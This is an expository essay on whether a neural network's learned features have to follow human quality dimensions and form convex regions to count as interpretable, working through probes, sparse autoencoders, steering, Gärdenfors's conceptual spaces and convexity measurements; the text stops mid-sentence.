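# Must a Neural Network's Concepts Match Human Quality Dimensions to Be Interpretable?

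## The question and the ideas behind it

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. They often do this by looking inside the network for things people already have words for. Suppose some researchers train a network to sort photographs of limes, bananas, grapefruit and plantains, and it sorts them without error. Limes are green and round, bananas yellow and long, grapefruit yellow and round, and plantains green and long. Colour and shape together tell the four apart, and most people would sort them that way, so the researchers look for colour and shape inside the network. They find a single direction in its internal activity that puts the fruit in the order lime, banana, grapefruit, plantain. They find no direction that runs from green to yellow or from round to long, and they can't think of any other quality, such as weight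 or sweetness, that would produce the order they found.

The researchers can write down every number in this network and point to the direction its sorting depends on, but they cannot tell a greengrocer what that direction stands for. This raises the question of whether anyone understands the network.

The question arises partly from a theory of human concepts. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors (2004) proposed that people represent things as points in spaces whose axes are qualities such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch, and that natural concepts are regions of a certain shape in those spaces. If human concepts have that form, a network's concepts might need it too for people to understand them. How plausible this is depends on how much of the form is required and on what counts as understanding.

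### Activation vectors, features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network works through an input in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for a given input is an activation vector. Real ones are long: Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, studied an image model with 768 numbers at each of its twelve layers. The fruit network can make do with three. Say that plain photographs of the four fruits give these vectors at its last layer:

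| Fruit | Colour | Shape | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lime | green | round | (2, 1, 0) |
| Banana | yellow | long | (4, 2, 0) |
| Grapefruit | yellow | round | (6, 3, 0) |
| Plantain | green | long | (8, 4, 0) |

Treating the three numbers as coordinates makes each photograph a point in space, and the four points lie on a straight line from the origin in the direction (2, 1, 0).

That direction is a feature, meaning a direction, region or other structure in activation space that tracks some regularity and can affect the network's output. Researchers use the word differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the components of larger circuits among the things called features. Single neurons have become less popular as the unit of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding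 AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. It adds that a concept need not have a natural human description. Elsewhere, the survey ties features to human-interpretable concepts, which would rule out by definition any non-human feature (one that a network uses but for which people have no ready concept). The looser definition is preferable because it leaves open whether such features exist.

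A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activation vectors to test whether they carry a given piece of information. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A probe for "yellow" would have to put bananas and grapefruit on one side of the cut-off and limes and plantains on the other. But the total changes by the same amount at each step from lime to plantain, whatever the weights are, so no cut-off can separate the middle two fruits from the outer two. The best probe gets three of the four right. A probe for "long" does no better, because the long fruits, bananas and plantains, come second and fourth.

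Despite this failure, the vector still contains information about colour, in the sense that anyone who knows the fruit is a banana also knows that it is yellow. A probe with two cut-offs would find "yellow" at once, but the network lacks a direction for colour. Barez and colleagues point out that probing does not in general supply causal evidence, so even a successful probe may pick up information that the network never uses.

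Researchers have to choose a probe's target in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no target. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the vector has numbers. Take a photograph of a grapefruit with a leaf still attached, and let its activation vector be (6, 5, 4). Suppose the dictionary has five entries, among them A = (2, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 2). Then

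3A + 2B = (6, 3, 0) + (0, 2, 4) = (6, 5, 4),

and the other three entries stay at zero. The general form is *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *h* is the activation vector, *D* the dictionary and *z* the list of amounts, here (3, 2, 0, 0, 0). Training adjusts the dictionary to keep two things small at once: the error in the reconstruction and the sum of the amounts. Pressure on the sum is what drives most of the amounts to zero.

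That procedure doesn't reward an entry for matching a human word. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) accordingly treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, which researchers add later, if at all. In the fruit network, B appears whenever the photograph shows a leaf, so the researchers label it "leaf". A appears in every photograph, with a value of 1 for limes, 2 for bananas, 3 for grapefruit and 4 for plantains, and the researchers have no label for it.

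### Three demands on a network's concepts

Colour illustrates what the theory of conceptual spaces would require. A quality dimension is a respect in which people can compare and order things, and colour has three: hue, saturation and brightness. These belong together because assigning an object a hue means also assigning it some brightness, though not a weight. A group of dimensions that belong together in this way is called a domain. Shape is presumably another domain, though its dimensions are less settled. In 2004 Gärdenfors thought the understanding of them was very sketchy, and *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) is an attempt to treat shape in the same terms.

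A concept is a region in a space made of such domains, and a natural concept is a convex region. A convex region contains every point between any two of its points. For example, every shade between a red close to orange and a red close to purple is also red. "Red or green" is not convex, because yellows lie between red and green.

A person who wants a network's concepts to look like human ones could mean that its dimensions should be human ones, such as hue or size. They could mean that the dimensions should group into human domains, with hue and brightness together. Or they could mean that each concept should fill a convex region, whatever the dimensions are.

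A network can meet any of these demands without meeting the rest. Gärdenfors remarks that ripeness and colour vary together in the space of fruits. A network that had only ever processed fruit might have good directions for hue and ripeness but link hue far more closely to ripeness than to brightness. It would then have human dimensions without human domains. A packing-house network could also have clean directions for hue and size, which are both human dimensions, and still have a category that is not convex because it includes small green fruit and large yellow fruit but nothing in between.

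The sorting network from the beginning is the opposite case. It has no direction for colour or shape, yet each fruit occupies a convex region: an amount of A between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as a lime, between 1.5 and 2.5 as a banana, and so on. Green is convex in human colour space, but the green fruit do not form a convex region in this network, because limes sit at 1 and plantains at 4, with bananas and grapefruit between them. A concept is therefore convex only relative to some set of dimensions. Anyone who gives up human dimensions but keeps convexity has to say whose space the regions should be convex in.

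A designer can build a space that satisfies all three demands. In *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, Banaee and Lowry (2026) built a space for chess strategies from seven dimensions, including material, mobility and pressure. They grouped the dimensions into three domains and represented strategies such as "king attack" as convex regions, using expert knowledge to set the boundaries. In their summary of the theory, each dimension corresponds to a "cognitively meaningful and interpretable quality". The space is interpretable because its designers included only dimensions they understood. Training a network does not guarantee a similar structure, so experiments are needed to determine whether one develops.

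### Three senses of "interpretable"

The question also depends on what a person must be able to do with a feature for it to count as interpretable. At least three answers are possible, and writers on the subject often switch between them.

The most familiar test is naming. A person can name a feature when an existing word or short description fits the inputs that activate it. Invented words don't count, since any feature could be given one. For large models, researchers leave most of the naming to software because there are too many features to label by hand. The largest sparse autoencoder that the AI company Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A second language model reads passages on which the feature is active, writes a description, and then uses it to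 predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The better the predictions, the higher the feature's interpretability score. Ronge and colleagues stress that such a description is based only on activations. It does not cover how the feature affects the model's output.

In a more practical sense, interpretability means control, so that a person can use the feature to predict and change what the network does. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines the predictive half by comparing two answers to the same input. The first is the network's answer, translated into the user's terms. The second is the answer the user works out after the input is translated into those terms. If the two always match, the network is interpretable to that user. Interpretability is then relative to the user and comes in degrees, since the answers may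 match on some inputs and differ on others. It is also hard to establish, because even a picture of ten by ten black-or-white pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible forms, about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too many to check.

To test the other half, researchers raise or lower the amount of a feature and let the network continue its computation, which they call steering. In the fruit network, adding one unit of A to the banana vector changes it from (4, 2, 0) to (6, 3, 0), and the network's output changes to "grapefruit".

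A person has learned a feature's concept when they can apply it without the machine. To test whether a trainee has learned A, we might show them several hundred fruits with their amounts of A, then hand them a papaya and ask how much A it has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines categorize the world differently and that people should coin new words for the machine concepts they need. They add that being able to refer to a concept is not yet understanding it.

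Feature A fails the naming test because no word or description fits it. It passes the control test, since anyone who reads off the amount of A can predict the label every time and can change one label into another by adding A. We don't know whether it passes the learning test. The trainee might learn to recognize it after a week, or might never do better than chance. Everyone can name feature B, the leaf feature, and nobody needs to learn the concept, but it is useless for control if adding more of it only slightly changes the network's confidence and never changes a label.

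In real models too, a feature can be easy to name but hard to use for control, or the reverse. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examined features in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. One feature responds to the word "primary", as is clear from the passages that activate it. Amplifying it did not steer the text usefully. At high strength, the model just repeated "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". Another feature promotes the word "hair", but this can't be seen from the passages that activate it, which scored 0 on a measure of fit that gave the "primary" feature 0.82 out of 1. With the right amplification, the "hair" feature still produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few features did well on both counts.

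Some researchers combine naming and control into a single standard. Ronge and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that a feature is human-interpretable only if it reliably responds to a human concept in the input and manipulating it changes that same concept in the output. Neither A nor B meets this standard. The standard is appealing because people who want to oversee a model would like to have both. But it also implies that a network might contain nothing interpretable even if a person can predict and redirect its every output, which seems odd.

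### Four views

The view closest to Gärdenfors's theory is that people can understand a network's concepts only if the dimensions behind them are human ones, grouped as people group them. A more permissive view is that the dimensions can be anything, as long as the concepts form convex regions. Tětková and colleagues found approximately convex regions in networks for images, sound and text. A third view, represented by Hewitt and colleagues, is that people can learn concepts that at first only the machine has. Finally, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers could locate a feature, measure it and establish what it does, and still find no human terms to express it.

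## The view that concepts must follow human dimensions

The view that a network's concepts must follow human dimensions needs an account of how human concepts use dimensions. Gärdenfors's theory offers one. It begins by modeling similarity as distance between points, so the more alike two things seem to a person, the closer together their points lie.

### Distances, properties and concepts

The right way to measure distance depends on whether the dimensions are integral or separable. Integral dimensions, such as pitch and loudness, belong to the same domain. Dimensions are separable if something can have a value on one without having a value on the other, as with hue and weight.

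If two things differ by *a* on one dimension and by *b* on another, the distance between them is

*d* = (|*a*|<sup>*p*</sup> + |*b*|<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

With *p* = 2 this is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line. With *p* = 1 it is city-block distance, the length of a walk along a street grid. Two tones that differ by 3 steps in pitch and 4 in loudness are 5 apart by Euclidean distance and 7 by city-block distance. Euclidean distance fits people's similarity judgments better when the dimensions are integral, and city-block distance fits them better when the dimensions are separable.

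Distance also determines what "between" means. A point lies between two others if going through it doesn't lengthen the path from one to the other. Under the Euclidean measure, only points on the straight line connecting the two qualify, while under the city-block measure, every point in the rectangle with the two at opposite corners qualifies.

In his 2000 book *Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors distinguished properties, which adjectives usually express, from concepts, which nouns usually express. A natural property, such as red or sour, is a convex region of one domain. A concept has regions in several domains, weights for the importance of each domain, and information about how the regions correlate.

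Gärdenfors and two colleagues gave the concept "apple" regions in the domains of colour (red and green), shape (roundish with a dimple), taste (sweet and sour), texture (smooth) and nutrition. The weight given to each domain can change which objects count as similar. Suppose a Granny Smith differs from a Red Delicious by 6 in colour, 1 in shape and 4 in taste, and from a green pear by 1, 4 and 3. With equal weights the totals are 11 and 8, so the pear is more similar to the Granny Smith. A person sorting fruit by outline might triple the weight of shape and halve that of colour. The totals would then be 10 and 15.5, making the Red Delicious more similar.

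The theory has more difficulty representing how regions in different domains go together. For example, red apples tend to be sweeter than green ones. But colour and taste are separable, so the city-block sense of "between" applies. If a sweet red apple and a sour green apple both belong to the concept, a convex region must also contain everything in the rectangle they span, including sour red apples and sweet green ones, so it loses the correlation. Lucas Bechberger and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger raised this problem with the concept "child", since age and height rise together, and preferred to give up convexity. The theory is easier to defend for properties in a single domain than for most nouns.

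### Why sorting by prototype gives convex regions

Convexity follows from a plausible way of sorting, in which people remember a prototype for each category and put every new thing with the nearest one. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people judge some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they judge robins to be better examples of birds than penguins are.

Consider shades of a single red hue, which differ only in saturation *s* and brightness *b*, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone learns "pink" from two samples at (1, 8) and (3, 8) and takes their average, (2, 8), as the prototype. They learn "scarlet" from samples at (7, 6) and (9, 6), with the average (8, 6). A new shade counts as pink if it is closer to the pink prototype:

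(*s* − 2)² + (*b* − 8)² < (*s* − 8)² + (*b* − 6)².

When we multiply this out, *s*² and *b*² appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves 3*s* − *b* < 8. The boundary is a straight line. If two shades give values of 3*s* − *b* below 8, any shade on the line between them gives a value between theirs, which is also below 8, so the pink side of the boundary is a convex region.

A prototype for "maroon" at (6, 2) adds another straight boundary, so a shade must now also satisfy 3*b* − 2*s* > 7 to count as pink. If two shades pass both tests, every shade between them does too. The region therefore stays convex however many prototypes we add. The squares cancel in the same way with any number of dimensions. Mathematicians call the resulting division of the space a Voronoi tessellation.

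Four samples were enough here to separate pink from scarlet over the whole range, and the learner has to remember only the prototypes. But the learner already compared shades by saturation and brightness before seeing any samples.

### The case for requiring human dimensions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how much our conclusions from evidence depend on the concepts we start with. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two claims imply different colors for every emerald first observed after the date. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition is more complicated, since if "bleen" means the reverse combination, we can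 define green in terms of grue and bleen just as easily.

Gärdenfors's answer, from 1990, was that people generalize only from natural properties, and that grue is not one because it isn't convex. Plotting grue requires a time dimension as well as the colour dimensions. If green is at 0 and blue at 10 on a scale of hue, and the date in grue's definition is year 0, then a green stone first seen in year −2 and a blue stone first seen in year 8 are both grue. A turquoise stone first seen in year 3 is halfway between them but is not grue.

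Convexity rules out grue only if the space already has the right dimensions, such as an axis from green to blue. If the axis ran from grue to bleen, grue would be convex and green would fall into two pieces. This is probably the best argument for requiring a network to have human dimensions. A network with a grue-like direction could have convex concepts and classify every example so far as people do, yet classify the next one differently. People would have a better chance of predicting how it would extend a concept if it shared their dimensions. But the argument shows only that unfamiliar dimensions are risky, because a person who had found the grue direction and worked out the date it depends on could predict the network as well as anyone.

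A related reason is that people rely on quality dimensions to learn concepts. Gärdenfors quotes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that without some prior spacing of qualities, all stimuli would be equally alike and nobody could acquire a habit. The learner of "pink" needed only two samples because the space already placed similar colors near each other. A trainee who lacks the dimensions of a network's concept has no such help and might have to memorize cases one at a time.

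Communication seems to support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds* (Warglien and Gärdenfors, 2013) models it with continuous mappings between people's conceptual spaces. A continuous mapping of a closed and bounded convex region into itself always leaves at least one point unchanged. Suppose "warm" covers 20 to 30 degrees, and whenever one speaker uses it for *x* degrees, the other's response leads the first speaker to revise that to 0.5*x* + 13. At 26 degrees the revision changes nothing, so they agree. In a ring-shaped region, which is not convex, a continuous mapping could rotate every point slightly and leave none in place.

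Warglien and Gärdenfors conclude that people with convex concepts can in general agree on a meaning even if they start from different spaces. This counts against the view that human dimensions are necessary, because it suggests that shared dimensions are less important. A defender of the view could reply with Jennifer Freyd's suggestion, cited by Gärdenfors, that people's conceptual spaces have the structure they do because people must share knowledge. Training a network to sort fruit does not require it to share knowledge.

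Gärdenfors also criticized neural networks themselves, writing in 2004 that to a large extent they "lack a higher-level theory of representation". He distinguished three levels at which one can describe a thinking system: symbols, conceptual spaces, and connections between neurons. For many purposes he found symbols too coarse and connections too fine. The criticism is fair, since a list of 768 numbers explains very little by itself. Answering it requires a good description at the middle level, but the dimensions in that description could be unfamiliar.

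### Evidence from colour words

The best human evidence for convexity comes from colour. Gärdenfors conjectured that every colour word in every natural language names a convex region of human colour space. The conjecture is only about the shape of the categories, because languages differ in how many they have and where they draw the boundaries. In 2004 he found strong support for it in Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 study, though he noted that the study covered only basic colour terms. The linguist Gerhard Jäger later tested the conjecture on the World Color Survey, which records how speakers of 110 languages name a standard set of colour chips. He found the categories to be convex apart from negligible deviations.

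Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby proposed an explanation for such categories in *Efficient compression in human color naming and its evolution* (2018). They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what matters. A colour vocabulary is simple if its words carry little information about the exact shade a speaker has in mind. It is accurate if a listener can recover that shade well from the word. The best vocabularies minimize

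complexity − *β* × accuracy,

where a larger *β* puts more value on accuracy and so favours more categories. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the languages of the survey, and American English, come close to the theoretical optimum, and that differences in *β* account for much of the variation between them.

The calculation takes as given a standard model of how similar different colours look to people, and explains why people divide that colour space as they do. If a network represented the similarities between colours differently, the same pressure towards efficiency would presumably give it different categories.

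The evidence is thinner outside colour. Gärdenfors points to a 1961 experiment on American English by Fairbanks and Grubb, in which the examples of each vowel filled a convex region on a chart of two sound frequencies. Igor Douven had people classify drawings of vessels as bowls or vases and found convex regions with few exceptions. Both cases are perceptual, and nobody has shown anything comparable for most nouns, let alone for abstract concepts.

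### Building the dimensions in

Some researchers have tried to give networks human dimensions by design. Experts supplied the dimensions and boundaries of Banaee and Lowry's chess space. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) fixed the domains in advance but let a network learn where the concepts lie.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers, and a decoder, which redraws the image from them. For each number, the encoder produces a mean and a variance, which define a bell curve of likely values. Shaikh and colleagues generated small images of shapes that varied in four domains (colour, size, shape and vertical position), with three options in each. They trained the VAE on 3,000 of these images, each with four labels, such as "blue, small, circle, top". The encoder had six numbers, one for each domain and two spare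 ones for anything left over.

What they added to the standard design was a bell curve for every word. "Red" has its own mean and variance on the colour axis, and those two numbers are the network's concept of red. Training on one image goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the image into bell curves, and the program draws a random value from each.
2. The decoder redraws the image from those values, and the program measures the error in the pixels.
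3. On each of the four labelled axes, the program measures how far the image's curve is from the curve of the correct word. For a small blue circle, it compares the colour curve with the curve for "blue" and the size curve with the curve for "small".
4. It adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the words' curves to reduce the total.

Training reduces the pixel error plus the sum of D(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *p*<sub>i</sub>) over the axes, where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the image's curve, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the word's curve and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. To classify a new image, the program picks the word with the smallest divergence on each axis.

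It worked well. The table gives the learned mean for each word and the accuracy on 300 test images. The last column is for a harder version, in which each of 12,000 training images had only one label.

| Domain | Learned means | Accuracy, four labels | Accuracy, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | blue −0.77, green −0.08, red 0.83 | 100% | 100% |
| Size | small −0.93, medium −0.20, large 0.56 | 99% | 95% |
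| Shape | triangle −0.49, circle 0.09, square 0.64 | 100% | 100% |
| Position | bottom −0.81, centre 0.04, top 1.07 | 97% | 92% |

The network placed medium between small and large without being given that order. In another experiment, the words for seven colours started at random positions but ended up along the colour axis in the order of the colour wheel: blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green.

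The researchers, however, chose the dimensions and used labels to assign colour to one axis and size to another. Shaikh and colleagues doubt that this amount of supervision would scale to realistic images. The model's design also guaranteed convexity, because the values above any given height of a bell curve form a single unbroken interval. The colour axis covers only hue, and the model treats the domains as independent, so it cannot represent the link between a banana's colour and its sweetness.

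The shape axis also has an odd order, with the circle between the triangle and the square. The decoder draws intermediate shapes for the points between them. People can name all three shapes, but it is hard to think of a quality that rises from triangle to circle to square. Even a network with human domains and human labels can end up with an axis a little like direction A in the fruit network.

Other designs do without labels. Shaikh and colleagues started from the β-VAE, a variant of the VAE that puts extra weight on keeping the compressed numbers close to a simple standard distribution. This can lead single numbers to control features such as the width of a chair or the lighting on a face. Bechberger and Kühnberger proposed to take the dimensions of a conceptual space from an InfoGAN, a network that learns to generate images from a few numbers that can be recovered from those images. In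 both cases, a person still has to look at what each number changes and decide whether it is a dimension they recognize.

### How far the authors go

None of these authors says that people cannot understand a network without human dimensions. In 2004, Gärdenfors called convexity a "necessary but perhaps not sufficient" condition for a natural concept, rather than for understanding a network. He also wrote that a robot's dimensions may be measured physical quantities that people do not perceive, such as the delay of a radar echo. Shaikh and colleagues want interpretable dimensions and show one way to get them. In *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2023), Tull, Shaikh and colleagues mention only a hope that explicit concepts will ease some of the problems of "black-box" networks.

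The strong claim is therefore partly a reconstruction. Roughly, the argument is that people grasp a concept by placing its instances along dimensions they already have, and that they cannot do this with a concept built on other dimensions, so they cannot grasp it. The theory of conceptual spaces gives some support to the first premise, but the second needs a separate argument.

Balkenius argues in *Are There Dimensions in the Brain?* that single brain cells do not code quality dimensions. A cell typically responds most to one stimulus and less to others the further they are from it. On this account, a dimension is a population of such cells that together cover its range, some finely and some coarsely. If that is right, it would be unreasonable to demand that single units in an artificial network correspond to hue or length, since single cells in the human brain may not either.

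Balkenius simulated 70 such cells feeding into one output and trained the network on two examples of a category, at 0.3 and 0.7 on a single dimension. By default, the network extended the category to everything between them. When Balkenius added a single counterexample at 0.5, the network learned a category with a gap instead of a convex one.

### Hernández-Conde's objections and the reply

Hernández-Conde makes the most detailed case against convexity in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. He argues, among other things, that sorting by prototype does not require convex regions. It guarantees only that each region is star-shaped, which means that straight lines from the prototype to any other point in the region stay inside. A five-pointed star has this property but isn't convex, because a line between two neighboring tips leaves the star.

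To prove this, let *P* be the prototype nearest to a thing *O*, and let *A* lie between *O* and *P*. Suppose another prototype *Q* were closer to *A* than *P* is. Then going from *O* to *Q* by way of *A* would be shorter than going from *O* to *P*, so *Q* would be closer to *O* than *P* is. This contradicts the assumption that *P* is nearest to *O*. The proof holds for every *p* of 1 or more in the distance formula.

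Convexity, however, depends on Euclidean distance. Take two separable dimensions, size and brightness, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (8, 4). By city-block distance, an object at (1, 8) is 9 from the first prototype and 11 from the second, and an object at (5, 0) is 5 from the first and 7 from the second, so both belong with the first. But the point halfway between them, (3, 4), is 7 from the first and only 5 from the second, so the first prototype's region isn't convex. Gärdenfors knew this about separable dimensions. Hernández-Conde adds that integral dimensions may not be exactly Euclidean either. In a 1972 experiment the best-fitting value of *p* was 1.7, and he finds that the boundaries between regions are already curved at that value.

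He also suggests that people might give more weight to concepts they know well. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and few foxes could multiply distances to the dog prototype by about 1 and distances to the fox prototype by up to 2. If the fox prototype is at 0 on a line and the dog prototype is at 3, weights of 2 for the fox and 1 for the dog make everything from −3 to 1 a fox and everything else a dog. An animal at −4 would then count as a dog even though it is closer to the fox prototype, which seems a strange way to sort animals.

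His examples from ordinary concepts are more troubling. Apples are red or green but not orange, which lies between the two, so their colours don't form a convex region. Swans are black or white but not grey, so their colours don't even form a connected region. An apple's outline isn't convex either, because it has a dimple.

Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces* (2019) that he never meant convexity to hold of necessity. He regards it as a prediction that experiments could refute, and says that listing the ways it could fail shows how much it predicts. The preprint, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, answers several objections. Gärdenfors agrees that prototype theory alone requires only star-shaped regions. He denies that he derives all convexity from prototypes, because "long" and "heavy" name convex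 regions but have no prototypes. He also says he knows of no psychological data that support weighting concepts by the number of examples.

He is clearly right about the apple's outline. In the theory, the set of apple shapes is convex, meaning that any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape. This doesn't determine whether an apple has a dimple. He admits that nobody can test directly whether the set is convex until someone specifies the dimensions of shape.

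The answer about swans is less satisfying. Gärdenfors says that colour does not help determine what a swan is. If someone found a yellow bird that was otherwise like a swan, people would call it a swan, much as European explorers did with the black ones. This is plausible, but if a theorist may drop a domain whenever its region turns out not to be convex, no concept could refute the prediction. We need an independent way to tell which domains belong to a concept, and his reply does not provide one. Anyone who tested a network's concepts for convexity could use the same loophole if they could choose afterwards which directions to count.

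Another problem is how to define "between" for colour. Mormann argues that convexity is "ill-defined and unstable" for many colour spaces. For example, two hues on exactly opposite sides of the colour circle have two equally short arcs between them. A straight line between two strong reds also passes through duller shades inside the circle, while an arc between them stays among strong shades. Whether a region counts as convex can therefore depend on which path we choose, even for colour, where the theory does best.

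### No fixed list of human dimensions

Even if all these objections failed, someone who wanted networks to use human dimensions would still have to say which dimensions those are. Gärdenfors thinks that some, such as the basic sensory ones, are innate or develop very early, while others develop later. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and separate the two only at about five. Three- and four-year-olds confuse "big" with "bright". Some dimensions also depend on culture. Some societies think of time as circular, and in others it hardly makes sense to speak of time as a dimension.

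Science adds more dimensions. Newton distinguished mass from weight, although people can't perceive the difference, and physics students now routinely learn it. Gärdenfors sees no difference in principle between this and a child's discovery of volume. He suggests that most scientific revolutions are changes of conceptual space. People can also use a concept for a long time without knowing its dimensions. For example, they used vowels long before anyone discovered the two frequencies that distinguish them.

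So it is hard to say what the requirement excludes. If human dimensions are only the innate ones, it excludes volume and mass, which people understand. If they are the dimensions people have at a given time, a network that sorted objects by mass would have been uninterpretable in 1600 and interpretable in 1700, though the network had not changed. Today it might be interpretable to a physicist but not to a four-year-old. If they include every dimension people could learn, direction A in the fruit network might be one of them, and we could find out by trying to teach it to someone.

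## The view that concepts need convex regions but not human dimensions

Because it is hard to say which dimensions count as human, one option is to drop that requirement and keep only convexity. A network's axes could then be anything, as long as each concept filled a region with no gaps or dents. The earlier fruit network has convex regions without human axes, and some simple geometry shows how general this is.

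### Convex regions on unfamiliar axes

Suppose a network takes in the size *x* and the brightness *y* of each fruit, and one of its categories covers everything from 0 to 1 on both scales. The category fills a unit square. The next layer computes

*u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*.

The corners of the square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), move to (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The category is now a diamond, which is still convex, but neither new axis is size or brightness alone. People have no word for size plus brightness, and a fruit with *u* = 1 could be small and bright, large and dull, or medium in both.

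The same is true of any affine map, which multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, provided the map can be undone. If *f* is such a map, then

*f*(*t* *h*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *t*) *h*<sub>2</sub>) = *t* *f*(*h*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *t*) *f*(*h*<sub>2</sub>),

so a point between *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> ends up between their new positions. Tětková and colleagues count this in favour of convexity, because it means the property doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. But for the same reason, no measurement of straight-line convexity can tell us whether the axes are human.

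Some concepts aren't convex even though everyone has them. On a scale of saturation from 0 to 10, vivid colours might fill the interval from 7 to 10. On a flat colour wheel, where hue is the angle and saturation is the distance from the centre, they form a ring. If vivid red is at (8, 0) and vivid green is at (−8, 0), the point halfway between them is (0, 0), which is grey, so the ring isn't convex. Converting separate scales for hue and saturation into the wheel bends straight lines, so the map isn't affine and may not preserve convexity. A network could arrange colours exactly as on the wheel and still have a region for "vivid" with a hole in it.

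### Two ways to measure convexity

Researchers have only a finite sample of activation vectors, so they can't check every point between every pair. Tětková and colleagues therefore score convexity as a percentage, in two ways.

To measure Euclidean convexity, researchers take two inputs that the network puts in the same class and find their activation vectors at a given layer. They mark ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the vectors, feed each point into the remaining layers, and record which class the network predicts. If it predicts the original class for eight of the ten points, the pair scores 80%. The class's score is the average over many pairs.

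The straight line between two members of a class may run through vectors that no real input produces. Graph convexity avoids this by using only vectors from the data. The researchers link each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest route along these links between the two members. The pair's score is the share of intermediate vectors on that route that belong to the class. Two members with a direct link score 100%, and two with no route score 0%.

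They applied both measures to networks for five kinds of data. Each network had first learned without labels, usually by filling in hidden parts of its input. They then fine-tuned most or all of it on labelled examples. To get classes from a network before fine-tuning, they left it unchanged and trained only a linear output layer on top.

| Data | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
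|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 84% |
| Movement, from wrist sensors | 4 | 25% | 72% | 77% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 60% | 69% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 13% | 85% | 94% |

The column for random labels is the baseline. With *C* classes of similar size, its scores are about 1/*C*, the chance that a random neighbour belongs to the right class. In all five domains, the real scores were well above the baseline, and fine-tuning generally raised them. For blood cells, graph convexity in the last layer rose from 78.4% to 98.9%.

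However, this baseline is easy to beat. Random labels scatter each class over the whole space, so any network that puts similar inputs near each other will do much better. A cluster shaped like a five-pointed star would also score far above 1/*C*, though it isn't convex. The results show that classes form clusters with few gaps, but they are weaker evidence that the clusters are convex in the strict sense.

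### Why the last layer is always convex

Part of the result follows from how classifiers work. A typical classifier ends with a linear layer that gives each class *k* a score *a<sub>k</sub>*, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*a<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*a<sub>j</sub>*).

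The class with the highest score also gets the highest probability, so to find the network's answer we only need to compare scores.

In the fruit network, suppose *t* is the amount of direction A, and the scores are 0 for lime, *t* − 1.5 for banana, 2*t* − 4 for grapefruit and 3*t* − 7.5 for plantain. These scores give the cut-offs at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Banana's score is the highest at both *t* = 1.6 (0.1, against 0 for lime) and *t* = 2.4 (0.9, against 0.8 for grapefruit). At the midpoint, *t* = 2, each score is the average of its values at those two points, so banana's must also be highest there (0.5, against 0 for both lime and grapefruit).

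The same reasoning works for any number of classes and dimensions. Tětková and colleagues prove that the region for each class in the layer before a softmax output is always convex. The proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it also holds for a network with random weights or one trained on random labels.

If we trained a network to answer "grue" or "not grue" from pictures of stones and the dates of their discovery, its last layer would have a convex region even for grue. Convexity can't exclude grue here because training creates new dimensions, and every category the network can output is convex in the last layer.

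So the perfect Euclidean scores in the last layer aren't a discovery about what networks learn. The scores in earlier layers are more informative, because the nonlinear layers that follow could in principle pick out a region of almost any shape. Graph scores are informative even in the last layer.

We can see why from the packing-house category of small green and large yellow fruit. Put the fruit on a single scale, with *x* = 0 for small and green and *x* = 10 for large and yellow. Let the network have two units,

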